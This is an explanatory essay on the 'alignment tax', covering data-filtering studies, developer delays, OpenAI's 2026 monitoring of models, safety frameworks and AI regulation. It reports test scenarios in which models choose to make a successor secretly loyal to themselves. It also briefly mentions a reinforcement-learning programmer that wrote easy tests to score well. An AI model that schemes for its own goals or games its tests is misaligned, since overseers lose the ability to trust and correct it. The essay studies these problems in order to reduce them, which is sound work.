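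Biologists may want some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use it when given the relevant passage. This is a weakness if anyone can connect the model to a search engine. But a company that keeps control of its model could give trusted scientists access to a database of the removed material, so filtering would hinder legitimate users less.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to Millidge's own proposal by filtering out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. They also trained models on extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's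 own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training to follow instructions. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
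| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without examples of AI in difficult situations may not have learned what good behaviour looks like. Part of the advantage remained after later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training had included good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

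Both methods had a small performance tax. After all the training, the average score on seven general tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 48% for the filtered one and 45–47% for the models with good examples added. Losses on some individual tests were larger. When the researchers added examples throughout training, the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. Adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training kept the average at 47%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also a much easier test than a long job with real opportunities to cheat.

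### Whether an unsafe agent can always achieve more

A short forum post, *There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, argues generally against hopes of this kind. It claims that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent could achieve it more fully, but unsafely. It calls this "probably true" and does not try to prove it.

A weaker version follows from simple mathematics. If A is the set of all possible agents, S is the set of safe ones and V(a) is how much of the goal agent a achieves, then

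max V(a) over A ≥ max V(a) over S

The best agent overall must do at least as well as the best safe agent, because the set of all agents includes the safe ones. A safe agent therefore can never have a negative alignment tax when measured against the best agent overall.

But the inequality also holds if the best agent is a safe one. If the best agent is unsafe, it might achieve 0.1% more than the best safe agent or ten times more, and the size of that gap determines whether the tax matters. Christiano thought society could probably cope with a 10% gap but not a tenfold one. There may also be a better unsafe agent that nobody knows how to build. In the programming experiment, nothing prevented ordinary reinforcement learning from finding a better programmer than MONA did, but it found one that wrote easy tests. Developers can choose only among the systems they can produce, and the safer one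 may be the best of those.

One reply to the post suggested that the trade-off depends on capability, with every agent essentially safe below some threshold and more and more agents unsafe above it. The commenter guessed that the threshold was not far above the ability of an average human. If that is right, the small taxes that O'Brien, Tice and their colleagues measured in 6.9-billion-parameter models are little evidence of how large the tax would be on a system powerful enough to carry out a dangerous plan.

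## Competition between developers, and regulation

A developer can accept even a fairly large alignment tax if no rival is close enough to take its customers. Millidge's third reason relies on this, because he expected a few large, cautious companies to make the market for advanced AI "extremely inefficient". He admitted that the race then starting between Google and the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership counted against this forecast, but he expected it to settle quickly into "a cosy and slow oligopoly", a market that a few sellers share without competing very hard.

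### How long OpenAI held GPT-4

Millidge's best evidence of slack was GPT-4. He was almost certain that OpenAI had finished it many months before Microsoft used it in the Bing search engine, and he was right. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 and confirmed in March that it ran on GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, about six months before it appeared in Bing and seven before OpenAI released it under its own name.

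OpenAI used much of that time for safety work. It recruited more than 50 experts to look for dangers, trained the model to refuse some requests and built systems to detect misuse. OpenAI said it spent six months on this partly because it feared a race in which developers would lower their safety standards. In Leike's terms, the delay was a time-to-deployment tax, and OpenAI could probably accept it because no competitor had released anything as good.

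Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the launch would affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI released the model in March anyway. It was still running adversarial tests on the launch version four days before the release. By then, Bing's users had been able to use a version of GPT-4 for about a month.

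### The market since 2023

Millidge was right that a few companies would lead. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models on sale. But Anthropic was a young start-up when he wrote, not a conservative giant, and other developers have stayed close behind. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Downloadable models still trail the best ones by some months. OpenAI predicted in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* that a few American labs would not keep the most advanced hacking capabilities to themselves for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

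Waiting also costs more than it did in 2023. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grows in six months by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day, and one waits six months to release its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If its rival keeps up with the trend in task length, the delayed model will compete with one that can manage tasks about three times as long.

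One LessWrong reader responded to Millidge's forecast by citing the nuclear arms race, which took more than half a century and enormous geopolitical changes to settle down. The comparison is imperfect because Millidge was writing about companies, which can merge or go bankrupt much more easily than states can. It fits better the more governments treat AI as a military asset.

### What developers gave up in 2026

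Even so, the leading companies have recently accepted some expensive delays. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra, and promised to slow development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A critical model, given suitable tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

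OpenAI was also dealing with an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to both problems. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

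The company also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

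OpenAI's overhead is twice the 10% performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. But Leike's figure was for a product on sale, while OpenAI's covers only monitored work, much of it internal. If that work used a quarter of a company's computing power, the overhead would raise the company's total computing use by 5%.

In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable model, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its close rival Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relayed OpenAI's account from TechCrunch, along with Anthropic's disclosure that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by six weeks. Both companies were still among the leaders in December, so a developer can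 clearly delay for a few weeks and stay competitive, but nobody has tested a delay of a year.

Another LessWrong reader pointed out that a safety tax can hurt even a developer with no competitors, because each extra step that must go right makes the whole project less likely to succeed. For example, a project with ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has about a 60% chance of succeeding. Adding five equally difficult safety steps lowers that to 46%. OpenAI's engineers had this kind of problem in August, when they had to check separately whether each paused job could safely resume. Millidge's argument about inefficient markets does not address this problem, since a monopolist would face the same odds.

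*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) offers evidence of restraint, though it is hard to interpret. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

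Millidge treated unreleased models as a sign of slack, and a company that refuses to sell its best model does give up revenue. But it can still use the model to write code and develop the next one, so it may give up very little in the race for capability. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which would be surprising in an oligopoly with little competition.

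### Promises that depend on competitors

A LessWrong reader supported Millidge by noting that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic already had safety teams and seemed to take catastrophic risk seriously. Since then, companies have gone further and published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks show how much these companies still worry about competition.

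Anthropic's original 2023 framework committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted from TIME in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It does commit to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make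 such an argument, it will wait until it matches them.

The first of these commitments makes safety depend directly on slack. If Anthropic has a four-month lead, it has promised to spend up to about four months on safety as needed. If a reckless competitor is level with it, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The fear is reasonable, but every developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic adds that the situation has not yet arisen.

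OpenAI included a narrower exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. In August 2026, after the problems with Astra, it announced that it would revise the framework again.

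These clauses count against Millidge's argument, because two of the three leading developers have written into their policies that a competitor's behaviour could change how much safety they provide. The pauses of 2026 show that the developers have some slack, but they evidently do not trust it to last.

### Whether governments can impose the tax

Millidge's fourth reason is that a government can make all companies accept a burden, even if each would accept it only when its rivals do. He says safety rules can "completely throttle progress" in nuclear power, where there is much less reason for concern than with AI.

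Nuclear power shows that governments can impose an enormous safety tax and keep it in place for decades. But Millidge thinks the nuclear rules are out of proportion to the danger, so the example is also a warning. A nuclear plant is easier to regulate than an AI model, because it is huge, stays in one place, and can't be quickly copied to another country.

Several LessWrong readers were doubtful about regulation. One recalled a US senator who brought a snowball indoors to argue that global warming was not real, and could not imagine explaining an alignment tax to such people. This reader suspected that regulation would do no net good and might help the worst actors. Another thought the most realistic way to pass a law was to make it benefit the established companies, so that they would support it. Such a law could reduce competition and create more of the slack that Millidge was counting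 on, but the public would rely on the same few companies to use that slack for safety.

One reader asked how a regulator would detect that a developer was building AI that needed to be safe, and what safety work the law should then require. Anthropic's policy contains a partial answer. For a model that could seriously help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Independent bodies would decide whether the argument was good enough. This avoids detailed technical rules that would soon be out of date, but the bodies would need a great deal of expertise and access.

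In 2021, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable. For instance, the people and computers that a developer uses to test a model can't be training the next one at the same time. He would reject a safety method if its tax were infinite and the safe system were too weak even to help with safety research. Otherwise, he thought, the lower the tax, the better. He hoped that a low tax, developers' own wish to keep control of their systems, and some form of legal or social coordination would together persuade everyone to accept the tax.

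Koen Holtman, another researcher, disagreed with "the lower the better". He argued that an outsider's ability to detect when a developer has broken the rules matters most, and that the cost to selfish developers is secondary. Byrnes agreed that detectability would help and added the point to his post, but maintained that cost matters too, because more people comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one, even when the law requires both.

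A simple model shows how the two ideas fit together. A purely selfish developer will pay the tax if

T < p·F + E

where T is the cost of the tax, p is the chance that a regulator will catch a developer who evades it, F is the total penalty, and E is the cost of hiding the evasion. Suppose T is $100 million, p is 10%, F is $500 million and E is $20 million. Evasion then has an expected cost of $70 million, so the developer cheats. Cutting the tax to $60 million would make it comply, and so would raising the chance of detection to 20%.

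### What the laws require

Legislators have done more than the readers expected, partly by borrowing from frameworks that developers had already published. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act in part to these frameworks. This helps with the problem of expertise, but it also means the regulated companies helped set the standard.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies, so the law does not favour incumbents in the obvious way. New York's law, in the amended form agreed in December 2025, resembles California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover models that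 could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The table lists the main duties in the laws as enacted and matches them to Leike's three taxes.

| Law | Duty | Likely tax |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Development; the others depend on the framework |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety report with each new frontier model | Development, perhaps a short delay |
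| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Development |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Development |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, including with deliberate attacks | Development and time to deployment |
| EU AI Act | Reduce systemic risks and secure the model | Potentially all three |

Most of these duties impose a development tax, the easiest kind for a large company to bear. Writing a report does not make a model worse. Only the European duty to reduce risks could clearly make a model worse, for example if a developer has to make it refuse more questions about biology.

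One document can satisfy several of the requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its framework under the Californian law and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Californian law requires developers to keep their own promises but largely lets them decide what to promise. A framework that permits weaker safeguards when a rival neglects safety could therefore be legal there.

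The penalties also differ. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under powers that the Act scheduled to begin in August 2026. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days of sales. A week's delay to an important product could cost more than the Californian fine, so California's law depends mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to obey it.

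### A limit that every developer would share

The leading companies have begun to ask for common rules. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to slow the most advanced AI. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident in their safety methods. They argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but 凤凰网 noted that they did not mention government involvement.

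OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

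The usual formula divides a model's total prediction error on a text by N, the number of tokens in it:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 910. The one that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has an error of 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,750 has an error of 0.52 per token and appears to be far past the limit.

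Dividing by the number of characters instead would largely solve this, but not the other problems. Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not fully capture what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. His figures also come from OpenAI's private code, so nobody outside the company can check them. An auditor enforcing such a limit would need a test text that no developer had trained on, and access to every developer's unreleased models.
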